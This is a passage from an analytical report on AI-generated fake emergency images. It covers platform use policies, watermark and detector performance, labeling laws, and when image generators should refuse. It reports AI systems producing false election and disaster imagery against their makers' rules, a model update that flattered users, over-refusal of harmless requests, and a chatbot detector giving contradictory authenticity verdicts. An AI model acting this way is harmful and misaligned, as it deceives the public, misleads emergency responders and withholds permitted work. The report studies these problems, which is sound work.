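A use policy works mainly as grounds for punishing users after they break it. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Adobe reserves the right to review requests and results, and to disable accounts. OpenAI can cut off people who break its rules, though they may appeal.

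Human reviewers can check only a tiny fraction of the images people make. Users create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). At ten seconds per image, checking them all would take more than 200,000 full-time employees. Software therefore has to select the images that people review, and little in a picture of a wolf on a city street would cause the software to select it.

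### How often do generators make false news?

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests image generators by asking them to illustrate false claims. OpenAI's new image generator made false images about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (October 2026). The generator was probably Images 2.5, which came out in September.

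The result is striking because OpenAI's written rules cover these pictures fairly well. They forbid election interference and pictures of people, made without their consent, that are realistic enough to confuse viewers. In early December, NewsGuard found that ChatGPT's new generator also readily forged front pages of real newspapers carrying false claims about European leaders (*Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, 2026). OpenAI's ban on impersonation arguably covers these forged pages too.

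Earlier NewsGuard tests gave similar results. In October 2025, OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced videos for 16 of 20 false claims. In December 2025, Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro produced pictures for all 30 claims tested. In February 2026, Google made a newer model, Nano Banana 2, the default in the Gemini app, and in March OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora.

Tests this small give only a rough rate. If the 20 claims were a random sample, the true rate for Sora 2 could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A generator that refuses one such request in ten could still score 30 out of 30. NewsGuard also chooses claims it already knows are false, so its percentages measure how a generator handles bad requests, not how much of its ordinary output is false.

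These tests mostly concern politics. The closest thing to a test of fake emergencies is an informal experiment described in *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, also from The Verge. Journalists easily got a picture of the White House on fire and met few safeguards. They tried only a handful of scenes, so the experiment shows that the generator could make such a picture, but not how often it would. No one seems to have independently tested how often current generators refuse requests for pictures of a range of local disasters.

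AI models, including those that only write text, often don't fully follow their companies' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. One cause is that companies train a model for several things at once. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users more, contrary to the company's own specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback during training.

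xAI has admitted to a more deliberate trade-off. A company filing describes the chatbot Grok's permissive modes as carrying heightened risks that include "misinformation or deceptive outputs," according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Offering such modes anyway sits awkwardly with a use policy that forbids fabricating information.

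### Refusing too much

A generator that refused every request would get a perfect score on NewsGuard's tests, so the results need to be read alongside tests of harmless requests. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues built one such test, OVERT, in 2025. It contains 4,600 harmless requests that look risky, across nine categories including violence, and 1,785 harmful ones. Leading image generators refused harmless requests in many of the categories.

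Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the harmless requests so that the generators would accept them, but the rewritten versions often lost part of what the original had asked for. Companies that hope to alter requests instead of refusing them could run into the same problem. For example, a watercolor of a flood suits a book cover but may be useless to an engineer who wants to show residents how high the water would reach on their street.

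OpenAI has publicly tried to refuse fewer requests. When it released the GPT-4o image generator, Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behavior, wrote that the company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and toward preventing real-world harm. The system card gave the generator one score for avoiding unsafe pictures and another for not refusing acceptable requests. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company also changed the Model Spec's approach in September 2025 from refusal to "safe completion," which it expected to make responses near its safety limits more helpful and transparent.

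These changes may have helped history teachers and filmmakers, but they probably also explain some of NewsGuard's results. A company that no longer refuses whole subjects has to pick out the harmful requests within them, and a false picture of a candidate can look much like an ordinary one.

Many users complain about the limits on image generators, but it is hard to tell from their complaints how common the problem is. *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines* (2022), a merged thread on Adobe's forum, has 188 replies and more than 122,000 views. A photographer started it because the AI features would not edit his or her classical nudes. People whose edits worked had no reason to post there, and filters screen for nudity much more heavily than for floods or fires. No study seems to have measured how often generators refuse harmless disaster scenes, so it is unclear whether refusals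 are much of a problem yet for safety trainers and disaster-film makers.

### Models that anyone can download

All these rules depend on a company running the generator. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy. Well-known open-weight image generators include Stable Diffusion (first released in 2022), Black Forest Labs' FLUX models and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Some versions can also edit photographs, as the men in Daejeon and Singapore did with commercial tools.

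Whoever runs a downloaded copy of an image generator decides whether any filter or watermark applies to it. The company that made the generator does not receive the user's requests, so it cannot refuse them or give the police a log of them, and it has no account to close. The license may forbid deception, but the company will probably learn of a violation only if the police or the press find one.

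Many people use open-weight models through websites that run the models for them, because running a good one at home requires an expensive graphics card. The website's owner can filter requests and keep records much as OpenAI does, so there can still be rules. But the rules now depend on many smaller companies, some of which attract customers by having few of them.

This makes refusals less effective. In the earlier illustration, five of 1,000 people who ask for a picture of a ruined bridge are hoaxers. If two of them turn to an open-weight model after a refusal, a company that refuses everyone prevents only three fakes and turns away about 330 honest users for each one, instead of 199.

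No one knows how many hoaxers would switch, but the known cases suggest many would not bother. The man in Daejeon used ChatGPT, Ye Lin used Gemini, and the fake intruders were made with Gemini, Snapchat and CapCut. Most of these people seem to have made a picture on a whim with an app they already had. The sample is skewed, because police can trace a picture more easily when a company has kept a log or the maker's phone has a record of it. A careful hoaxer with a downloaded model may never appear in the news.

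## Do watermarks and labels work in an emergency?

A company whose generator makes a realistic fake can still mark it. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, to the images its tools produce, about a month after a man in Daejeon used ChatGPT to make a picture of a wolf at a road junction. If he had made the picture in June, a Korean official could have uploaded it to a page on OpenAI's website and probably learned within a minute that it came from ChatGPT. But the official would first have had to suspect the picture, know that the page existed, and guess which company's generator to check for.

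### How the marks work

A visible label is text or a logo that software prints on an image. Anyone looking at the picture can see it, including a frightened parent or a busy dispatcher. Google's Gemini app has put a small logo in the corner. But a logo helps only people who know what it means, and it is easy to miss on a phone and easy to crop off.

SynthID puts a watermark in an image's pixels. Google trained two neural networks together, one to alter pictures too slightly for people to notice and the other to detect the alterations. During training, its engineers compressed, resized and otherwise changed the altered pictures so that the networks would learn a pattern that survives ordinary sharing. When Gemini finishes an image, the first network adds the pattern across the picture before the user receives it.

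The second network scores a picture on how strongly it shows the pattern. Google must then choose a threshold, the score above which it will report a watermark. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, nearly all ordinary photographs score below 40, and freshly marked images score above 80. After people compress and repost a marked image several times, it might score 45. A threshold of 60 would miss it, while a threshold of 35 would catch it but also flag some ordinary photographs. A company can avoid some of both errors by reporting middle scores as unclear.

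Gemini can also give an unclear result, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Two common reasons are that the picture has too little detail to hold a watermark and that the AI edit was too small.

Provenance metadata under the C2PA standard is a signed record of what the generator did, such as creating an image or editing an upload. The generator also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. A viewer's software later recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. If both checks pass, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since.

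Checking a picture's provenance record takes seconds, but many apps drop the record when people post or forward the picture. Gemini also accepts only records that use recent versions of the standard and come from products on an approved list, and it may label others invalid. An official in a hurry could mistake "invalid" for a sign of forgery when the cause is an old program or a software bug.

Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach signed credentials to the photographs they take. These signatures may eventually help emergency services more than marks on fakes, because a valid signature on a picture of a burning roof is evidence that a camera took it. Many phones still don't sign their photographs, so a missing signature is little evidence that a picture is fake.

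### Which detector reads which mark

Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023. By November 2025 it had marked over 20 billion pieces of content, and that month it began letting anyone check an image in the Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). In May 2026 it extended the check to Gemini in Chrome and to three of its search tools. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that OpenAI adopted SynthID the same week, improved its metadata and opened its own checking page. The Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs were also adopting the watermark.

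The companies use the same watermark but have no shared detector. EBU Spotlight (2026), a guide from the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, compares the main detectors.

| Detector | What it recognizes | Formats |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID on content from Google's tools; Content Credentials | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI | SynthID and Content Credentials on content from OpenAI's tools | Images, audio |
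| Meta | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Images, video, audio |
| TikTok | Content Credentials and watermarks from ByteDance's tools, including CapCut | Images, video |

A fake made with ChatGPT today could therefore carry SynthID and still test negative for a watermark in Gemini. An official who doesn't know which generator made a picture has to try all four detectors, and a picture from an open-weight model may have no mark to detect.

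Gemini users must also sign in, and they can check only about ten images in 24 hours. That is enough for a worried parent, but a control room could reach the limit within minutes during a flood. In May Google launched a detection service that other organizations can build into their own software, which would suit a control room better.

### Fakes that the watermark exposed

Senator Mitch McConnell was hospitalized after an emergency call on June 14, 2026, and then largely disappeared from public view. A viral picture on Reddit and X seemed to show him in great distress, covered in tubes. Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in the picture, and the watermark had survived screenshots and reposting, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). This was probably not the first such success, since SynthID had already helped expose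 a fake arrest photograph of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by January.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has used the SynthID watermark to check pictures made with OpenAI's and Google's tools. Its *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports that SynthID traced a picture of the home secretary to OpenAI's tools. Another picture, closer to a fake emergency image, showed masked men with axes at a Birmingham hospital after a real stabbing in the city. Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* concluded that someone had made or edited it with Google's AI tools, and police said there had been no disorder at the city's hospitals. Police could confirm that with people at the hospitals, so the watermark was probably more useful to the public than to them.

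SynthID usually seems to survive ordinary sharing. Indicator tested ten slightly edited screenshots of Gemini images, and Gemini recognized all ten. With only ten images, though, the true recognition rate could be as low as about 70%. Gemini failed to recognize another image after much heavier changes. Meta's watermark appears weaker, since Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta said the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

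These successes came from fact-checkers examining pictures that were already famous. A search team has to decide whether a picture is real when nobody else has examined it, often within minutes.

### The crocodile checks

According to *Fake crocodile sighting at Pandan Reservoir investigated by police* (Singh, 2026), Singapore's water agency, PUB, announced on the night of August 21, 2026, that the crocodile picture was fake, more than a day after it heard of the sighting. PUB had reason to take the picture seriously because its staff thought the animal was probably an estuarine crocodile, a species that lives in the straits on either side of Singapore, and a real crocodile had closed three beaches in May.

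PUB tried several AI detection tools on the crocodile picture (IBTimes UK, *AI Crocodile Hoax Halted Water Activities at Singapore Reservoir for Two Days*, 2026) and got "inconclusive" results (CNA, *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results*, 2026). PUB does not seem to have publicly named the tools or said whether any of them could read SynthID. Singapore's government uses both commercial and in-house detection tools, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Threat assessment of coordinated deepfake or synthetic media campaigns*, but that statement was not about the crocodile picture.

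The missing detail about how PUB checked the picture matters because Ye Lin made it with Gemini, so it should have carried a SynthID watermark. PUB may have used only detectors that judge a picture by its appearance. Or it may have asked Gemini and got an unclear answer, either because the watermark had weakened as people forwarded the picture or because the crocodile was too small an edit in a wide stretch of water.

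If PUB didn't check for SynthID, a free test that takes about a minute might have saved it most of a day's searching. If it did check, the watermark failed in the kind of case where it should help. Emergency agencies that publish such results could help others by naming the tools they used.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament in September that a forensic examination "may be done" when police investigate edited photographs submitted to mislead the authorities. Such an examination helps a prosecutor more than a search team, which needs to know whether a photograph is genuine before it sets out.

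### When Gemini contradicted itself

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Journalists asked Gemini to check the White House version for SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content, and published its answer that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture. When they asked again, according to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026), Gemini first called the picture "an authentic photograph" without mentioning SynthID. Less than an hour later, it answered that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI.

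Google could not reproduce the first answer and did not explain the difference. Nobody outside the company could tell which answer was wrong, because the public then had no other easy way to read the watermark. When Kohli and Richardson announced the feature, they wrote that Gemini combines the watermark check with "its own reasoning," which may partly explain the difference. The second answer seems to have come from that reasoning alone. Chatbots are poor judges of this. Seven AI models failed to identify where photographs had come from in a study covered by an AFP report that Space Daily carried.

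A hoaxer could do real damage with an answer that wrongly calls a fake authentic. A screenshot of an answer like the second one the journalists got would have helped Ye Lin when his supervisor doubted him.

In July the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a simpler fault in Gemini. Staff opened four chats and uploaded one real file and one made with AI to each, varying the order. Each time Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second, according to Schenk's *Warning*. An official who uploaded a fake and then nine real photographs in the same chat could have seen all ten flagged. Google told Lead Stories on July 16 that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

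Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The politicians could have been wrong about some of the pictures, since they may not have known that a phone or an assistant had used AI to tidy them up. Even then, the label would have misled readers who took it to mean that the scene was invented, because "made or edited" covers both a fake fire and a photograph of a real one that somebody brightened with AI.

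Putting the detector in a chatbot makes these faults harder to spot, because the user sees a confident sentence instead of a score. OpenAI's separate page at least avoids the problem of mixing up files in a conversation.

### Detectors that judge appearance

Other detectors look for traces that generators tend to leave, so they work on pictures without a watermark. In spring 2026 NewsGuard tested five of them on 15 real photographs connected with the war between the United States and Iran. The tools misclassified the photographs as AI-generated 13% of the time (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). ScamAI got six of the 15 wrong, while Hive and Sightengine made no errors.

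The researchers then used AI to change the meaning of each photograph, for example by adding smoke so that a nuclear plant looked demolished. The men in Daejeon and Singapore altered their own photographs in much the same way. Sightengine, which had made no mistakes on real pictures, caught only five of these 15 fakes. AI or Not caught all 15 but wrongly flagged one real photograph. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images in the test, so running more tools would often have left an official more confused.

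ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can make real pictures look synthetic, and that pictures from war zones often have these features. Pictures of floods and fires that bystanders take at night with shaking hands often have them too. A detector tuned on clear, well-lit photographs may therefore do worst on the pictures that emergency services receive.

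People who want to deny a real event can use AI detectors' mistakes to do so. After false rumors that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, he posted a real video of himself in a café. The detection tool Hive rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited the score as proof that he was dead. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that blurred the background.

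### A real emergency that looks fake

Mistaking a real picture for a fake is worse than the reverse, because it can leave somebody in a burning house, while believing a fake usually only wastes a trip. Suppose a control room receives 1,000 pictures during a flood, and 50 of them are fake. A watermark detector finds the mark in 27 of the fakes and wrongly flags one real picture in 1,000. An appearance detector catches 40 of the fakes but wrongly flags 13% of real pictures, the rate in NewsGuard's test. The other numbers are illustrative.

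| Detector | Fakes flagged | Real pictures flagged | Real pictures as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 27 of 50 | About 1 of 950 | 4% |
| Appearance | 40 of 50 | About 127 of 950 | 76% |

If staff ignored every picture the appearance detector flagged, they would avoid 40 wasted trips but turn away 127 real calls for help, so an emergency service could not use the detector this way.

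The watermark detector looks far safer, but ignoring what it flags would still cost more than it saves. Avoiding 27 false alarms saves $270,000 at $10,000 each, the figure used earlier to estimate the cost to a toolmaker. It also means ignoring about one real emergency. If one ignored emergency in ten led to a death, and a death cost $5 million, as in the Wichita settlement, the expected loss would be about $500,000.

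This calculation exaggerates the danger when a dozen people report the same flooded street, because the crew will go anyway. It is most realistic for a lone report from a quiet road. In either case, staff can use a flag to decide which pictures to check first, without cancelling a response because of it. They can check a picture by phoning the sender or looking at a nearby camera.

The opposite result, "no watermark found," deserves even less weight, and a dispatcher should learn almost nothing from it. In this example, the check finds no watermark in 23 of the 50 fakes. Google tells users on its help page that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI did not make or edit the image. That statement is too strong, because Google acknowledges on the same page that a watermark can become undetectable after many alterations.

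### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels reduce belief, though not by much. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. Labeling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect. So labeling a picture as AI-generated is a weak substitute for labeling it false.

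Some of a fake's influence can remain even when people believe the warning. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a fake video of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warned participants still tended to let the video affect their judgment of the person's guilt, including many who believed the warning. A labeled fake of a flooded road might have a similar effect. A driver who avoids the road loses little, but a dispatcher who half-believes the fake may still send a crew.

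Labels on some pictures can also make the others look more trustworthy. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand asked people which headlines they would share. Without any warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without one. People seem to have assumed that somebody had checked the unmarked ones.

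AI labels can have a similar side effect. For *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants found false claims less credible when a labeled AI image accompanied them. But they also found true claims with labeled AI images less credible, and they found false claims with ordinary photographs more credible when they were seeing labels on other posts.

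That last finding is a problem for anyone dealing with miscaptioned photographs. These never get an AI label, so they would seem more credible under a system that labels other images, as would fakes from open-weight models that add no watermark. As more companies mark their images, the public may come to treat a missing mark as proof that an image is real.

In these experiments, ordinary people judged posts at leisure. No study seems to have tested how labels affect dispatchers or people who think they are in danger.

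### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. It divides duties between the company that provides a generator and whoever uses it. EBU Spotlight overstates the law in its summary, which is that all AI-generated or modified content in the EU must now carry a label.

Providers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic images, video, audio and text so that others can detect them as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. Standard editing that does not substantially change the original is exempt. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to give providers of generators already on the market until December 2, 2026, to add these marks. For a large company, the fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

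The Act requires "deployers" of AI to visibly disclose deepfakes, which it defines as AI-made or AI-altered media that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The fake wolf in Daejeon and the fake crocodile in Singapore easily fit that definition. But people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers, so a man who faked a crocodile for his own amusement would probably not have to label it in Europe. For most pranks, the law therefore requires only the provider's hidden mark.

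If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the person responsible need only disclose that the deepfake exists, in a way that does not spoil the work. A disaster film is more evidently fictional than a single frame taken from it. The exception relaxes only the visible disclosure, so the frame should keep its hidden mark after it leaves the film. European lawmakers seem to have anticipated the objection that helped defeat California's compulsory label on satire.

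The European Commission also had experts write a voluntary code of practice on marking and labeling. The first draft, from December 2025, asked companies to let the public check content for free and to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. When OpenAI adopted SynthID, it likewise said that "no single provenance technique is enough on its own."

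China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, cover platforms as well as generators. Generators must add a visible label to realistic synthetic images and a record to the file's metadata. The accompanying national standard requires the height of the label text to be at least 5% of the image's shorter side. Platforms must check for the metadata and tell viewers when they find it. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content to be AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected synthetic.

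A Chinese AI company may give a user a picture without a visible label on request if it has made the user responsible for labeling and keeps a log for at least six months. This is a sensible compromise for designers who need clean images, and the log lets police identify the user. Despite the measures, a probably AI-generated clip of the Jiangsu bridge collapse aired on television in February 2026, and arrests over fake disaster pictures have continued.

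India's rules, which took effect on February 20, 2026, cover synthetic media that depict a person or event in a way viewers would probably mistake for the real thing. Services that let users make such media must label them prominently and, where feasible, attach permanent metadata with a unique identifier. After objections, the government dropped a draft requirement that the label cover a tenth of the picture. Services must also use reasonable technical measures against unlawful synthetic media, and the examples in the rules include deceptive depictions of events that did not happen. This is closer to a ban on making fake emergency images than anything in the European or Chinese rules, but it applies only if the image breaks some other law.

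California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly visitors. A 2025 amendment set its starting date at August 2, 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in each image, including the company's name, the system and the time of creation, and must offer a free tool that can detect it. They must also offer a visible label, but the user decides whether to include it. Because satirists don't have to label their pictures, the law should be easier to defend in court, although a company could still object to the hidden disclosure as compelled speech. From January 2027, large platforms must also look for provenance data and show users what they find.

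OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all opened public detectors in 2026, perhaps partly because California requires a free tool. But the law only requires each company to recognize its own images, which is part of the reason an official has trouble with four detectors. A later amendment could fix this by requiring companies to recognize each other's marks.

### Is a mark a disclaimer?

A mark on a picture could meet the conditions for an American broadcaster's disclaimer if it made clear that the scene was not real, was visible to viewers without any effort, and stayed on later copies.

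| Mark | Makes clear that the scene is not real? | Reaches viewers without a check? | Stays on copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible logo or "AI" label | Partly | Yes | Until someone crops it |
| Visible label describing the change | Yes | Yes | Until someone crops it |
| Invisible watermark | No | No | Usually |
| Provenance metadata | It could | No | Often not |
| Hidden mark that a platform turns into a visible label | Depends on the wording | Yes, on that platform | If the hidden mark survives |

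Only the second row comes close to meeting all three conditions, and generators rarely print such a label, partly because a company often cannot vouch for what happened. If someone uploads a photograph of a real flood and asks Gemini to sharpen it, "this did not happen" would be false. But a label could truthfully state what Gemini added. Ye Lin's supervisor would have immediately understood "crocodile added with AI" printed across the bottom of the picture.

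An invisible watermark alone does not work as a disclaimer, because viewers who have no reason to doubt a picture will not check it. The most promising use of hidden marks is therefore the one in the last row of the table, which China requires and California will soon require of large platforms. It still does not cover private messages, where the fakes in Daejeon, Singapore and Maryland all started.

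What counts as reasonable also depends on the audience. Nobody can expect a frightened husband to test a photograph of an intruder on his couch before he calls 911. But an emergency service can use software to check every incoming picture for every company's marks before a dispatcher opens it. The software would show the result beside the sender's number and the view from the nearest camera, and the dispatcher would still decide whether to send a crew.

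## When should a model refuse to make a fake emergency image?

Marks help only when somebody checks for them, so an AI company still has to decide which fake emergency images its model should make. The model could refuse all requests for realistic ones, fulfill them all and leave hoaxers to the police, or decide based on the details of each request.

### Refusing every realistic emergency

Nobody seems to have published a full defense of this policy, so this report assembles the case for it from the warnings of people who deal with the fakes. Emergency-management researchers at York University in Toronto write that people under stress rely on mental shortcuts and share whatever is most sensational, which lets AI-generated misinformation disrupt disaster response. The BC Wildfire Service in Canada had to warn residents about AI pictures of wildfires and firefighting aircraft, which had apparently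 spread in a local Facebook group, according to *Don't believe everything you see* (Prince George Citizen). *AI Visual Rhetoric in 2025 Wildfires* (2026) describes a widely noticed fake from that year's California wildfires that showed the Hollywood sign in flames. The stakes are higher in war. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes fabricated footage of strikes during the standoff between India and Pakistan in May 2025, along with a fake audio clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert.

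A supporter of this policy could say that the people harmed by a false alarm never agreed to the risk, while an honest user who is refused loses only photorealism and can still get a watercolor. The rule is also simple, because the model doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions. As a precedent, many image generators refuse all nudes, partly because they can't tell whether the person shown has consented.

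The comparison with nudes depends on how much honest users lose when a model refuses, and realistic images of emergencies have more practical uses than nudes do. Emergencies are also hard to define, because a smoky kitchen or a car in a ditch could be an emergency or a minor mishap.

### Making them all and punishing the hoaxers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument for putting most defenses somewhere other than the model in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email. The email may mention only a document and a close deadline, while the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. A picture of a ruined bridge is similar, because the lie is usually in the message that goes with it.

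Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put defenses, such as email filters, where attackers use a model's output. They would also have companies search their records for misuse afterwards, when an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps alongside a known attack. The blog Educated Guesswork reaches a similar conclusion, calling safeguards in company-run models only "modestly effective" and noting that skilled users can turn to open models.

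Neither source discusses fake emergency images, but the argument easily applies to them. A company would mark every picture and keep a log, control rooms would check what they receive, and the police would pursue hoaxers. These defenses would also catch some miscaptioned photographs.

Punishment best deters people who think about it beforehand, though, and the men in Daejeon and Singapore both said they made their pictures for fun. Nobody has found the maker of the Lancaster picture. Email filters have also had about two decades to improve, and emergency control rooms don't seem to have comparable filters for pictures.

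The phishing example is also weaker here because emails are far too broad a class to refuse, while realistic photographs of a named bridge in ruins, on the night of an earthquake nearby, are a narrow one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the balance varies in this way, and they call a blanket refusal of nudes a worthwhile trade-off even though it turns away people with legitimate requests.

### Deciding by the details of the request

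*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. For false alarms, that would mean the model refuses or alters a small number of risky requests, while marks on the images, emergency control rooms and the police deal with the rest.

Companies already do something like this. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI warned that the new image generator could make more convincing fakes of sensitive scenes involving "real people, places or events," and counted such images as policy violations. Its current usage policies mention only a person's likeness, so it is unclear how strictly OpenAI treats fakes of places.

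The card also has some evidence about altering requests. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to break its rules. In the generator's ordinary mode, 22% of the pictures broke them. In its slower thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to turn bad requests into safe ones, 6.7% did. Software then checked the prompts and finished pictures, and in both modes fewer than 1% of the pictures broke the rules and got through. The prompts covered every kind of forbidden content, including sex and violence, so a picture of a wolf at a junction might get through much more often.

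A policy based on details works only if the details separate hoaxers from honest users, and fire brigades put that to a hard test.

### Why fire brigades want pictures of fires that never happened

In September 2024 LFV Bayern, the association of Bavarian fire brigades, published *Verwendung von Simulationssoftware für die Ausbildung*, a guide for instructors. It tells them to photograph a real building in their own area, add flames and smoke with software, and show trainees the result on a tablet while they scout the site. This lets trainees practice on buildings where they might one day fight a fire, and lets brigades with few call-outs rehearse rare events. The guide recommends AI programs for better results, naming Gemini and Copilot, and adds that many have free versions.

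The men in Daejeon and Singapore made their fakes almost exactly this way. A model that refused every such request would stop some hoaxers, but also volunteers preparing for a fire at the village school.

Other trainers use synthetic emergencies in less risky ways. In Firehouse's *Four Uses of AI to Improve Fire Service Training Programs*, Edward Tracey, a fire captain in Rochester, New York, recommends making drill material with image generators, as long as an officer checks the results. Engineers at Iowa State University are building a game, with AI-made videos of up to a minute, in which a violent windstorm hits a farmers' market and players decide where to send ambulances. Iowa Public Radio's *ISU engineers are creating a computer game to train emergency responders* (2025) reports that the county's in-person exercises can take 18 months to plan. The German research project *Projektumriss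 feir* (2026) is developing a training platform with AI-generated scenarios because firefighters often have only seconds to judge a scene, yet many courses still use miniature models seen from above.

*Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) tested AI-generated images of roadwork hazards that could cause accidents. A panel of experts judged 81.1% of the single images acceptable for teaching, but sequences showing a hazard developing over time contained more errors. A failure rate of about one in five is not a major obstacle, because an instructor can discard a bad image and generate another.

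Fake disaster images can also help rescuers indirectly, as training data for software that estimates damage from aerial photographs after a disaster. This software does badly in regions where it has seen no damaged buildings. *Robust Disaster Assessment from Aerial Imagery Using Text-to-Image Synthetic Data* (2024) used an image generator to add damage to aerial pictures of undamaged places. Training on the results raised accuracy from 25% to 54.4% in one difficult test. That is still a poor score for a tool that might direct rescue teams, but the gain is large.

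Teachers have uses for such pictures too. *Sicherheitsbewusstsein mit Unterstützung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Wolfrum, 2025) includes AI pictures of the Bavarian parliament, Neuschwanstein Castle and Nuremberg's main station in ruins, and suggests that classes discuss what they would do if their own school or supermarket looked like that. It leaves out the dead and injured as unnecessary, warns that such pictures could retraumatize pupils who have fled a war, and says teachers must label them.

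Most of these users could accept a visible label. Trainees know they are in a drill, so the word "EXERCISE" printed across the smoke barely affects them, but it ruins the picture for someone trying to fool the fire service. A company can therefore discourage hoaxers by offering everyone the same labeled picture, without judging who is honest. Economists call this screening. However, a film designer may need an unlabeled image, and damage-assessment software might learn to recognize the label instead of the damage.

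### Turning the legal tests into policy tests

Hoax laws offer seven tests that a company might borrow. Some work on a request as they stand, and others need a substitute.

| Legal test | Can a model apply it before making the picture? | What the model or company can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity: was the message untrue? | Yes, but it separates nobody | Does the picture itself show that it is fiction? |
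| Knowledge: did the sender know, or intend to deceive? | Only with a substitute | What share of the people who send this request would be planning a hoax? |
| Believability: would a reasonable person believe it? | Yes, and again on the finished picture | Could a stranger take it for a record of a real event? |
| Subject matter: is it on the law's list? | Yes | Would anyone send a crew, close something or flee? |
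| Foreseeable harm: could the sender expect it? | Yes, if the model knows the place, the date and the news | Is there somewhere to go, and a reason to go now? |
| Actual harm: did anything happen? | No | Nothing beforehand |
| Cost: what did the response cost? | Only with a substitute | What do false alarms of this kind usually cost? |

Requests for fake emergency images differ in whether the picture still looks like fiction outside the conversation. Falsity doesn't help a model decide which requests to refuse, because everyone who asks for a generated scene knows it is invented.

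Believability is the hoax-law test that applies best to image generators. The judge in the Brahm case used the standard of an ordinary sensible person, which suits a generator well because the company can't know who will see the picture after the first recipient forwards it.

A fake emergency image can be believable even when its subject is absurd. In August 2026, police in Britain and Ireland had to deny that a serial killer dressed as the Cat in the Hat, the Dr. Seuss character, was at large, according to gen-ai.news' *Photos of ‘Cat in the Hat Serial Killer’ Are AI-Generated, Police Say* (2026). One force told residents that "Cat in the Hat was not in your driveway." The pictures imitated crime-scene photographs, and a stranger in a costume could be outside someone's house.

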